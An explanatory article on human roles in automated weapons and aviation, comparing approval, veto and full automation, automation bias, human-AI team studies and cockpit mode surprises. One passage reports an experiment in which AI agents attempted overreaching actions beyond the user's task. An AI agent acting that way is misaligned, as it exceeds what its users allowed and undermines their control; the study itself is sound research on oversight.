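# Removing humans from the loop in military and safety-critical autonomy: acceptance, surprise and manpower

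## What does it mean to take a human out of the loop?

Taking a human out of the loop means letting a machine carry out an action that no person approves, steers or can stop in time. Armed forces and aviation have moved in that direction, one function at a time, since the Second World War. Some warships can fire at an incoming missile without an order. Airliners fly most of a route under computer control, and some drones head home by themselves when the radio link fails. People still do much of the work in all of these systems, and the practical dispute is usually about which parts they should keep.

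The word "loop" comes from control engineering. A sensor takes a measurement, a controller compares it with a goal, an actuator changes something, and the sensor measures again. A thermostat and a heater form such a loop without a person. If someone reads the thermometer and works the heater, that person is part of the loop. In everyday speech, "in the loop" has a weaker meaning that covers a colleague who is copied on emails. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object that the phrase now mainly reassures people, because it doesn't specify what the person can see, when they can step in or whether stepping in changes anything. They accept it for remotely controlled robots, where signals travel to a machine and back. Weapons and aircraft are machines of that kind, so the phrase can still have a definite meaning for them if it refers to one particular action.

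A human is in the loop when the machine cannot take a given action until a person approves or commands it. A human is on the loop when the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when the machine acts and no person can intervene in time, or when nobody is watching. By this definition, an operator who has a stop button but too little time to press it is out of the loop, regardless of how the manual describes the role. Other writers use these terms more loosely. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) report in *Meaningful Human Command* that military robotics still has no agreed vocabulary, although many writers borrow the US Defense Department's test for an autonomous weapon, which is whether it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

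### A ship's missile defence, set up four ways

When a warship comes under missile attack, for example, the steps are always the same. Radar picks up a contact, and then a person or a machine works out its course, judges whether it is hostile, ranks it against other contacts, chooses a weapon, fires, and checks whether the shot worked.

The division of labour matters because the time to decide can be very short. Suppose a missile flies at 300 metres a second, a ship first detects it 24 kilometres away, and the ship must fire before it comes within 6 kilometres. The missile covers the 18 kilometres between those points in 60 seconds. If the radar and computer need 10 seconds to form a reliable track, 50 seconds remain for the decision. A missile three times as fast leaves 10 seconds. If five of these faster missiles arrive together, an officer who considers them one at a time has two seconds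 for each.

With manual control, sailors read the radar screen, plot the contact, decide and aim. The computer contributes a picture at most.

Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for approval. The ship's computer tracks the contact, ranks it and displays a recommendation to engage. The officer compares the recommendation with whatever else the crew knows, perhaps that a friendly helicopter is due back, and presses the button to approve it. The computer then aims and fires. The human is in the loop because no weapon leaves the ship if the officer is busy or unsure and does nothing.

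Management by exception reverses the default, so the machine announces an action and carries it out unless a person vetoes it in time. The computer does the same tracking and ranking, signals that it will fire in, say, eight seconds, and fires unless the officer vetoes it. The officer sees the same screen and may have the same training, but doing nothing now counts as consent. The human is on the loop only as long as eight seconds is enough to understand the situation and react.

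In the fourth arrangement, the computer searches, selects the target, fires, assesses the result and moves to the next contact without waiting for anyone. The crew may first learn of the engagement when they hear the gun.

Some naval defence systems have both a mode in which an operator fires and one in which the system does. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy developed in the late 1970s as a last defence against missiles, has a manual mode, in which the operator fires after the system has identified a threat and recommended fire, and an automatic mode, in which the program handles everything from search to kill assessment. A Navy training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, describes a similar choice in the Ship Self-Defense System, which merges the tracks from several sensors. This system either displays a recommendation to its operators or, in automatic mode, fires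 the weapons, jams the attacker's radar and launches decoys itself.

Management by consent and management by exception differ most when the person fails to act. An overloaded officer lets a real missile through under management by consent, but lets the ship shoot at whatever the computer has misidentified under management by exception. Which error is worse depends on the situation. Near a civil air route in peacetime, a wrong shot could be a catastrophe, while in a fleet battle a few seconds' hesitation could lead to the loss of the ship. Management by consent can also fail unnoticed, because an officer who approves every recommendation without examining it still satisfies the procedure.

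Supervisory control is a broader term that spans these arrangements. A person sets goals, monitors and intervenes from time to time while a computer does the continuous control. On ships with Aegis, the US Navy's main air-defence system, operators enter "doctrine statements", parameters that govern how the programs respond in a given tactical situation. One might tell the system to engage anything that approaches fast and low from a certain sector without giving a friendly identification signal. An officer who entered that rule an hour ago may have no part in the shot it produces, even though the shot follows from the decision to enter the rule. People who disagree about whether a human controls such a weapon sometimes do so because one is considering the decision to fire and the other the decision to enter the rule.

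The flight computers of most modern airliners follow the whole programmed route unless the pilots change it, which is management by exception. But the Airbus A320 will not begin its programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot enables the descent, which is management by consent for that step.

### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known attempt to classify these arrangements comes from underwater robotics. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined how an operator at the surface could share control of a vehicle and its mechanical arm with a computer. Divers were dying doing deep underwater work, and nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do it alone. Laboratory arms of the period suggested a middle way. An operator taught the arm once how to undo a nut: grip, turn half a circle, pull, and repeat if the nut resisted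 the pull. The operator could then run the whole sequence by pressing a button, and take back control at any moment.

Sheridan and Verplank described the possible divisions of labour as ten levels. The table lists these levels in the condensed form that later authors popularised, alongside the ship's missile defence.

| Level | What the computer does | The ship's missile defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The crew plots, decides and fires |
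| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen lists every usable weapon and decoy |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows the best three |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen recommends one weapon, which the crew operates |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | The weapon fires when the officer consents |
| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | The weapon fires at the end of a countdown |
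| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The weapon fires and the screen reports it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The officer must call up the record of the shot |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The program determines which shots to report |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The weapon fires with no report and no veto |

A human is in the loop at levels 1 to 5. Level 5 is management by consent, and level 6 is management by exception. From level 7 upwards, the scale describes what the computer tells the person but not whether the person can still stop it. This omission matters for a level 7 gun that fires in bursts, because an operator with a working stop switch is out of the loop for the first rounds and on the loop for the rest.

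Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, went back to the 1978 version and found that the condensed list had left out a good deal. The original three-page table listed the human's and the computer's functions in separate columns, with arrows to show how each depended on the other. Its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied the levels to entire vehicles and missions. Sheridan himself remarked that people had taken the published descriptions "more seriously than were expected".

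Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels can be ranked in order. A computer that only filters options ranks low on the scale, but its filtering may determine the choice if the person has no other way to learn what the options are. On the ship, an officer at level 3 chooses freely among three contacts but never considers the fourth because the program left it off the screen.

Their other objection is that the word "autonomous" has two everyday senses. One is self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without help, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when it cleans a room. The other is self-direction, the freedom to act without outside control. A machine that does every part of a task unaided but waits for a person to start it is fully autonomous in the first sense and not at all in the second. Whether a machine counts as fully autonomous also depends on the size of the task, and almost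 any machine does if the task is small enough. The driverless cars in the Urban Challenge, a race organised by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, had to find their own way round a course, but none could have gone to the shop and bought groceries.

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation. For the ship, acquiring information is the radar search, analysing it is working out what the contact is and where it is going, deciding is choosing whether to engage, and acting is aiming and firing.

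Real systems often automate some of the four stages more than others. SAGE, an early example, was the network that directed the air defence of the United States from the late 1950s. According to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, SAGE took in data from radars around the country, automatically generated tracks of the reported aircraft and showed operators which defences were in range. Acquisition and analysis were therefore highly automated, but the operators decided when to engage. When a soldier picks out a tank by eye and launches a missile that steers itself, the decision is manual and the action is automatic. Even a jet that a pilot is flying by hand usually has a yaw damper, which continuously corrects the tail's side-to-side swing without any attention from the crew.

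The division can also change during a mission. An airliner may land itself in fog and then need its pilots to steer it to the gate. A warship may require human consent for every shot in coastal waters and switch to automatic fire when an attack begins. Calling either one "fully autonomous" is vague unless the speaker names the function and the phase of the mission.

### What the Defense Science Board found in 2012

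The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reaches the same conclusion. The Pentagon had asked the board, a committee that gives independent advice to the US Secretary of Defense, how to use autonomy more aggressively and what stood in the way.

Its main finding was that the armed forces underused the automatic functions they already had. Automatic take-off and landing, navigation between set points, path planning and automatic return after a lost radio link all worked, but their use varied between types of vehicle. The causes the board listed included poor design, badly coordinated research and the haste of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Units often first learned to use the systems in combat, and commanders had to assign extra staff to work around their limitations. The co-chairs also cited operators' lack of trust that a given system would work as intended.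 The board wrote that some military leaders imagined computers taking uncontrolled action, which also held back adoption.

These are the judgements of an expert panel that reviewed technology, research and service plans. They show that experienced insiders saw distrust as a real obstacle. Measurement would be needed to establish how common that distrust was among operators and whether it was justified. Much of the autonomy then in the field had bypassed formal testing because of the demands of war, so operators who were reluctant to use it may have had good reason.

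The board reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of "levels of autonomy" and called them counter-productive. In its view, they focused attention on the computer rather than on how the computer and operator work together. They also implied that a vehicle could stay at one level for a whole mission, when several functions run at once and each may need a different division of labour. Programmes that treated the levels as a development plan, moving from one to the next, produced brittle machines that did well in the situations their designers expected and badly in others, so people had to handle what the machines could not.

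This criticism is of how planners used the scale, and the board said they had misread Sheridan's work. The ten levels are still useful for describing one step in one task. For design, the board recommended asking who does what at each rank of command, how that changes between phases of the mission, and what losses come with a gain in any one respect. For example, a missile defence tuned to recognise known missiles very quickly may cope poorly with a new one.

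The board held that the true value of unmanned systems lay in extending and complementing people, not in directly replacing them. Machines could stay on watch without tiring, enter dangerous places and react faster than any person. It wrote that "there exist no fully autonomous systems", since humans supervise all of them at some level. Humans can supervise a system and still be out of the loop for a particular action, as in the automatic mode of Phalanx. The board also thought that, with proper design, existing technology should let vehicles operate with fewer people and let one person run several of them. Its preference for extending people over replacing them is therefore advice about what to aim for, and leaves open how many jobs a well-designed system could remove.

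### Why people want humans removed, and three claims about what follows

The most pressing reason to remove a human is speed, as the fast-missile calculation shows. NAVSEA, which equips the US Navy's ships, presents rapid reaction with little dependence on operators as the core of Aegis. Unreliable radio links are another reason. Enemies can jam them and water blocks them, and a vehicle that needs approval for each action is useless when the link drops. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) lists slow reactions and unreliable links among the problems that autonomy could ease, along with danger to crews, missions that outlast human endurance and more data than people can read. Cost also matters, because armed forces pay, train and house every operator. The last reason is human error, which analysts around 1990 counted as a factor in roughly two-thirds of airline accidents,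 but this argument is weaker than it looks because the people who design, program and maintain the machine also make mistakes.

Three claims that recur in the literature challenge these hopes. The first is that systems lack acceptance, meaning that operators or institutions resist fielding them or using them as designed, even when they work. The second is that automation surprises the people responsible for it by doing something they did not expect or cannot explain, sometimes with fatal results. The third is that removing people from the controls saves fewer staff than promised, because the work moves to maintenance, data analysis and supervision, a pattern sometimes called the "autonomy paradox". Sheridan and Verplank expected something similar in 1978, writing that as computers took over some human functions, the demands on others would grow.

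Claims about acceptance, surprise and manpower need different evidence. Acceptance is evident in what institutions permit and in how often operators switch a function on, override it or leave it off. Evidence of surprise comes from incident reports and from experiments that test whether people can predict what the machine will do next. A fair measure of manpower counts everyone the system needs, including people far from the vehicle.

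The three can also vary independently. Airline pilots disliked the first autopilots that followed radio beacons and often switched them off near a station. They knew what the devices did, but objected that the abrupt turns disturbed the passengers. Smoother equipment later removed that complaint. The Boeing 747-400 flies with two people in the cockpit where earlier 747s needed three, a lasting reduction in crew. Pilots of the Airbus A320, an airliner of the same generation and also built for two, have reported noticing late in an approach that the wrong automatic mode was engaged.

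## How do approval, veto and supervision compare in experiments?

No arrangement performs best in every experiment. Management by consent works well when one person supervises a few machines and has time to consider each proposal. When the workload rises, the machines wait for answers and performance can drop sharply. Letting the computer choose the action usually improves results as long as the computer works properly, but people then tend to be slower and less effective at taking over when it fails.

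### Consent against exception, with up to four drones

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception. Twelve people supervised one, two or four simulated drones that had to find targets. One group had a decision aid that was always right, and the other had an aid that was right 95% of the time. Nobody told the participants which kind they had.

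*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviewed this experiment and a 2004 follow-up. With up to four drones, management by consent produced the best performance scores, the most trust and the best ratings of situation awareness (knowing what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next). Management by exception did worse, although it left operators with less to do. Unreliability reduced operators' trust more as the number of drones grew. Operators trusted the system more when they took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions.

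Twelve people is a small sample, and other experiments have had opposite results. Cummings and colleagues also cite work from their own laboratory in which management by exception improved performance when operators scheduled and carried out high-level tasks for several drones. In the same line of work, operators with little to do performed well whatever support they had, but under a heavy load their performance under management by consent could fall dramatically. The type of task may explain part of the disagreement. A slightly poor schedule often does little harm, while a late one can make a drone miss its slot, so it helps if the system proceeds by default. Misidentifying a target does far more harm, so a pause for thought is worthwhile.

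A pause for human review only helps if the person uses it to check the proposal. Cummings and colleagues describe an experiment by Dunlap and colleagues (2006) in which a computer proposed targets and routes for four, six or eight armed drones. The operator could accept the plan, reject it or submit another. Because the proposals were usually correct, operators began accepting them automatically, and at the higher levels of automation the drones attacked more objects that were not targets.

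Involvement doesn't always raise trust either. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, had people review a simulated system that drew boxes around objects in photographs. Some participants only marked whether the system was right, while others corrected the boxes. Those who made corrections rated the system as less accurate and trusted it less, although its accuracy was the same for everyone. The effect disappeared when the task was picking out the words that best indicate a text's topic, which is partly a matter of opinion. The photograph task is closer to deciding whether a radar contact is a missile, because that question has a right answer. An officer who spends a watch correcting a computer's mistakes may therefore come to think the computer is less accurate than it is.

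### What happens when the computer hands back control

People who take over a system they have been monitoring often respond more slowly and perform worse than people who have been controlling it. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. The usual explanations are that people who monitor lose track of the situation, trust the machine too much and get out of practice.

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested how dividing a task between a person and a computer affects those three outcomes. They split the task into four functions: monitoring, drawing up options, choosing one and carrying it out. They then defined ten levels of automation by assigning each function to the person, the computer or both. These levels differ from Sheridan and Verplank's ten.

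In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997), thirty university students watched boxes of different colours and sizes move at different speeds towards the centre of a screen. They were rewarded for eliminating boxes and penalised for each box that reached the centre. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, control went back to the student for one minute at three random moments. In the other two, the screen froze three times and the student answered questions about the situation.

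| Level | Draws up options | Chooses | Carries out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action support | Person | Person | Both | Students dealt with far more boxes than by hand |
| Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer | Same gain, but poor recovery after a handover |
| Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer | Among the fewest boxes missed |
| Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer | Among the fewest boxes missed, but poor recovery |
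| Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer | No significant difference in performance from the rigid system |

The "rigid system" is close to management by consent, because the student had to pick from the computer's list and the computer then did the work. Under "supervisory control", the computer also made the choice. Performance did not differ significantly between the two, so there is no evidence here that the human choice improved or harmed routine results. With only thirty students and ten levels, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

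Recovery was worst at the two levels where targets went into a queue in advance, batch processing and automated decision making, so it did not worsen steadily as the computer took on more. Kaber and Endsley think the students concentrated on future targets and overlooked what was happening at that moment, including the computer's failure. An officer who approves a list of engagements ahead of time could have the same difficulty.

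Performance was worse when the person and the computer drew up options together than when either did it alone. The students understood the situation best at levels of automation where they did not have to choose the strategy alone, presumably because they had more time to look at the screen. Automated decision making was one of those levels, but it was also one of the two with the worst recovery, so better understanding did not guarantee better recovery.

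### Where along the four stages the cost rises

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. One system counted as more automated than another if it covered later stages of the task, did more within a stage, or both. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the analysts ranked the conditions in each experiment by automation and by outcome, then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings matched. Tau is +1 if every step up in automation goes with a higher outcome, −1 if every step up goes with a lower one, and 0 if there is no consistent pattern.

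More automation went with better routine performance (an average of +0.51 over 16 experiments) but worse performance after the automation broke down (−0.34 over nine experiments). It also went with lower workload (−0.24) and poorer situation awareness (−0.29), but these two patterns were weaker and varied between experiments. Of the eleven experiments that measured awareness, four found no effect and two found an improvement. Researchers call the overall trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the farther they fall.

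The harm to performance after a breakdown seems to increase most at the boundary between the second and third of the four stages, where a system goes from helping people understand the situation to helping them choose what to do. On the ship, a display that labels a contact "probably a missile" is at the second stage, and one that recommends firing a particular weapon is at the third. In the six experiments that compared systems across this boundary, the figure for routine performance rose to +0.68, and the figure for performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90.

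The analysts' explanation is that people who choose actions themselves stay familiar with the situation, so they can act when the computer stops. If so, management by consent and management by exception have the same weakness, because the computer selects the action in both. A person who must approve each shot still has authority over it, but gets less practice at choosing what action to take.

The evidence for the −0.90 is limited because only two of the six experiments appear in the published table with results for takeover after a breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both. The direction fits the wider set of nine experiments, but the size of the jump needs more evidence. The analysts also found no middle level of automation that gave the benefits without drawbacks. They advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a breakdown would be serious.

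### Automation bias, and advice from an algorithm

Approval only protects against a machine's mistakes if the person notices them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it, even when other evidence contradicts it. It can cause an error of commission, in which the person acts on wrong advice, as when an officer approves a shot at an airliner that the computer has labelled hostile. It can also cause an error of omission, in which the person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

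*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment in a national-security setting with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to say whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 10 or 7 seconds for each round. They gave an answer, received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In some rounds they received no advice. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

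People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an algorithm, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

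Other influences were about as large. Harder rounds raised switching by 3.5 percentage points, and describing the algorithm as well tested raised it by 1.7. Each practice round a person got right lowered it by 1.1 points, which suggests that people who could do the task relied more on themselves.

Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is close to guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser, so a switch is not in itself a sign of bias. Participants also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas under management by consent, the officer who approves shots usually sees the computer's recommendation first and may never form an independent view. The experiment gives good evidence on who is easily swayed, but it doesn't measure how many wrong recommendations an officer would approve.

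### When a person makes a good machine worse

Suppose an officer checks every recommendation conscientiously. Whether that improves the decisions depends on which of the two, officer or machine, is more accurate.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It expressed each comparison as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the results. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

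| Comparison | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks that involve a decision | −0.27 |
| The same, when the AI alone is better than the person | −0.54 |
| The same, when the person alone is better than the AI | +0.46 |

People usually did better with an AI's help, but when the AI alone outperformed the person, adding the person usually made the results worse. In more than 95% of these human-AI systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in management by consent.

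Two tasks from one research project illustrate the pattern. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. People overruled the AI too often when it was right. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the same kind of AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

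Wilson and colleagues cite this research in their case against the phrase "human in the loop", and infer that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. That inference goes too far, because the −0.54 compares the human-AI pair with the AI alone, not with the results before the AI improved. If an AI improves from 73% to 90% and the pair improves from 69% to 80%, the pair's shortfall grows from four points to ten, but it still makes better decisions than before.

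For weapons, these results support removing human approval in only some cases. Accuracy scores usually count every error equally, but shooting down an airliner is worse than missing a decoy. An officer may also know something the computer does not. A person who only looks at the same radar track, less accurately than the computer, adds delay and probably some errors. Approval is more valuable when the person brings separate information or judges whether the shot is permissible.

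*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, September 2026) qualifies the meta-analysis's poor average result. It re-examined the 74 underlying papers and found that the typical study gave people little opportunity to learn, with one session of about 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the 74 papers had any condition with such feedback.

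A person and an AI together averaged +0.12 against the better of the two alone when there was feedback, and −0.17 when there was none. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Most of these estimates are uncertain, and the +0.30 rests on only 24 of the 370 comparisons. None of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so something else about the ten studies could account for the result. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

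If their explanation is right, it matters for air-defence crews, who seldom learn in real operations whether a rejected recommendation was correct. Exercises with an immediate debriefing could give crews that feedback.

### The time budget, and rules written in advance

An example with invented numbers illustrates how each arrangement affects the time available. Suppose a ship detects a missile 25 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second. The missile will arrive in 25,000 ÷ 300, or about 83 seconds. The example assumes that the officer needs 20 seconds for a considered judgement, and it leaves out the computer's processing time.

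If the procedure requires separate approvals to declare the contact hostile, give it priority, assign a weapon and fire, the four approvals together take 80 seconds. By then the missile has covered 24 kilometres and will hit the ship in about three seconds, which leaves an interceptor almost no time to reach it.

| Arrangement | Ship fires after | Missile's distance | What the officer has judged |
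|---|---|---|---|
| Four approvals | 80 seconds | 1 km | Every step |
| One approval of the whole plan | 20 seconds | 19 km | The plan as a whole |
| Veto within 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 19 km | The plan as a whole, if the officer is free |
| Veto within 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 23.5 km | Very little |
| Rule authorised in advance | At once | 25 km | The rule, but not this contact |

Most of the saving comes from merging four decisions into one, which management by consent also allows. Changing approval to a 20-second veto saves no more time if the officer answers promptly, but it limits the delay because the ship fires even if the officer is busy. A five-second veto saves another 15 seconds but gives an officer who needs 20 seconds too little time to intervene. Real systems can have similar time limits. According to Cummings and colleagues, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence missile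 had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's solution during the war in Iraq.

The difference between approval and veto is clearer when several missiles arrive at once. If four arrive together and the officer takes 20 seconds to approve each shot, the fourth shot leaves after 80 seconds. With 20-second vetoes, the four countdowns run at the same time and all four shots leave after 20 seconds. This makes the ship much safer from missiles, but the officer has examined only one of the contacts, and the other three have had no human check.

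Authorising a rule in advance, as with the doctrine statements in Aegis, lets people make the judgement without time pressure. This helps only if they can foresee the situations in which the rule will apply. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested that ability directly in an experiment, although with office software. It compared three ways of controlling AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Some users approved actions one at a time, some used an automatic mode that still sent them prompts, and some wrote their own rules beforehand. The agents attempted both actions that the task required and overreaching actions that the user should have blocked.

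Rules written in advance gave the weakest protection. In the first randomised sample of 94 people, they blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did, and 19 points less than the automatic mode. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, so the true size of the 25-point gap could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 40 points. The rules did let slightly more of the required actions through. Approval was also unreliable, since users who saw each request approved 40% of the overreaching ones.

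Naval officers write doctrine for a narrower set of events than a computer user faces, and staffs can test the doctrine in simulation before anyone relies on it. The result is still a reason not to assume that people express their intentions better in advance than on the spot.

### Which arrangement suits which conditions

Management by consent is easiest to justify when there are few decisions, the person has enough time for each, the person judges better than the machine or has information it lacks, and a wrong action would do more harm than a late one. In the drone experiments of Ruff's group, people had few decisions to make and enough time for each. When proposals arrive faster than a person can examine them, either the proposals queue up or the person gets into the habit of approving them unexamined.

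Management by exception becomes more attractive as delay becomes more harmful. Suppose the officer does not respond in time. Let *p* be the probability that the computer's target really is a missile, *L* the loss if the ship fails to shoot at a real one, and *W* the loss from a wrong shot. Doing nothing has an expected loss of *p* × *L*, and firing has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *W*, so firing is the better default if *p* is greater than *W* ÷ (*L* + *W*).

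If commanders near a civil air route consider a wrong shot nine times as bad as a failure to shoot, the ship should fire by default only when the computer has more than a 90% chance of being right. In a fleet battle where failing to shoot is four times as bad as a wrong shot, the threshold drops to 20%. These ratios are invented, and a navy would struggle to agree on real ones. The probability that the computer is right, *p*, also depends on the setting. A computer that is almost always right about missiles in battle may be wrong about most of its alarms in peacetime, when hardly any contacts are missiles.

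Full automation with human supervision works best when the machine is clearly more accurate than the person, the situations are familiar and there is no time for a useful check. It works worst when the person must take over after a breakdown, so designers who expect to rely on people taking over have reason to leave some decisions to them, even if routine performance suffers a little.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to trained crews. In the 2014 meta-analysis, 14 of the 18 experiments used students. Three used experts in realistic simulations of drone control, air traffic control or flying. The analysts found no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, but three experiments are too few to rule out an effect.

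The best direct comparison between future officers and civilians is more encouraging. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft task from the nine-country experiment to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed 14% of their answers after advice, and the civilians changed 23%. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, as people should if their trust is calibrated to evidence of reliability. The description made almost no difference to the civilians.

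Training is one possible reason, and skill at the task is another. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, so they needed advice less. They also took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians, and had more experience with AI. The cadets were students in an introductory international relations course, so their results may not apply to trained missile crews.

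In *Performance, workload, and situation awareness in manual and automation-aided rendezvous and docking*, Du, Niu and colleagues (2019) studied people docking a simulated spacecraft by hand and with automatic help. Automation was associated with lower workload and better situation awareness, both of which were associated with better docking. They concluded, however, that automation can also impair highly experienced operators in several respects.

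Failures are also far more frequent in the laboratory than in real use. Endsley and Kaber's students had to take over three times in ten minutes, so they had good reason to stay alert. A crew may see thousands of correct recommendations before a wrong one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Real crews may therefore check a machine better than students because of their training, but worse because of their long experience with a reliable machine. The experiments are a better guide to which arrangement is likely to fail under which conditions than to how often a trained crew will err.

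## Why does automation surprise the people who run it?

Automation usually surprises people by following rules that they have forgotten, never learned or cannot see in operation. Often the machine is working as its designers intended. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew together a series of cockpit studies and found that surprises are most likely when the machine acts without having just been instructed to, its users have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

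Surprise can build up slowly, while startle is a reflex to something sudden and intense, such as a loud alarm. During a startle, the muscles tense and the heart speeds up, usually for a few seconds at most. A pilot who notices that the aircraft has flown past the point where it should have begun to descend feels surprise but probably no startle. A clearer display might have prevented that surprise, but it won't prevent the startle reflex to a loud noise.

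### Hidden modes and interacting functions

An airliner's flight management system, the computer that flies it along its programmed route, works in modes. Each mode is a set of rules for what the autopilot controls, such as altitude, speed or rate of descent. Short labels on the main flight display show which modes are active. A mode can change when a pilot presses a button, but it can also change automatically when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or nears a speed limit.

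Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, asked pilots of the Boeing 737-300 to describe times when the system had surprised them. Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded. Most often, the pilot had set the autopilot to climb or descend at a fixed rate that was too high to keep the airspeed within limits. The system then switched to a mode that protects the airspeed, which could sharply change the rate of climb or descent.

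Several functions can also combine to produce behaviour that is hard to trace to any one of them. One crew had programmed a cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000, and they did not update the computer. At the point where the descent should have started, the aircraft stayed level, although the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the descent mode were all on. By the time the pilots had worked out why, the airspeed had fallen from 280 knots to 190. The computer then took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to regain the planned path.

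A similar gap in understanding contributed to the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 that hit the seawall short of the runway at San Francisco in 2013, killing three passengers. The pilot had overridden the automatic throttle by hand and believed that it would resume controlling the speed. He also expected a protective feature to keep the aircraft from flying too slowly. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, that feature did not work in the throttle's "hold" mode, and other Asiana pilots also had gaps in their knowledge of the throttle. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, found that such an error was more likely because the system was complex and was inadequately described in Boeing's documents and the airline's training. It also blamed poor communication between the pilots, weak supervision and fatigue.

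The same entry can have different effects in different modes. In *Autonomous Horizons*, a briefing on autonomy, Greg Zacharias, then chief scientist of the US Air Force, gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. In his account, the crew wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode where their entry set a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute. At a normal approach speed, that is roughly four times as steep.

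Other surprises occur when automation operates near the limits of the conditions it was designed for. Zacharias describes a DC-10 whose crew set the autopilot to climb at a constant vertical speed. Climbing is harder in thin air, so the autopilot kept raising the nose to hold that speed until the wings no longer produced enough lift and the aircraft stalled. It fell more than 10,000 feet before the crew recovered.

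### Bainbridge's ironies

In all these cases, the designers relied on a person to notice the problem and step in. Bainbridge (1983) explained why people are badly placed to do that in *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about industrial plants but includes some examples from aircraft. She pointed out that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can, then leave operators the tasks they cannot automate and the job of watching for failures. Operators therefore have to handle the rare, hard cases with little practice, because the machine does everything else.

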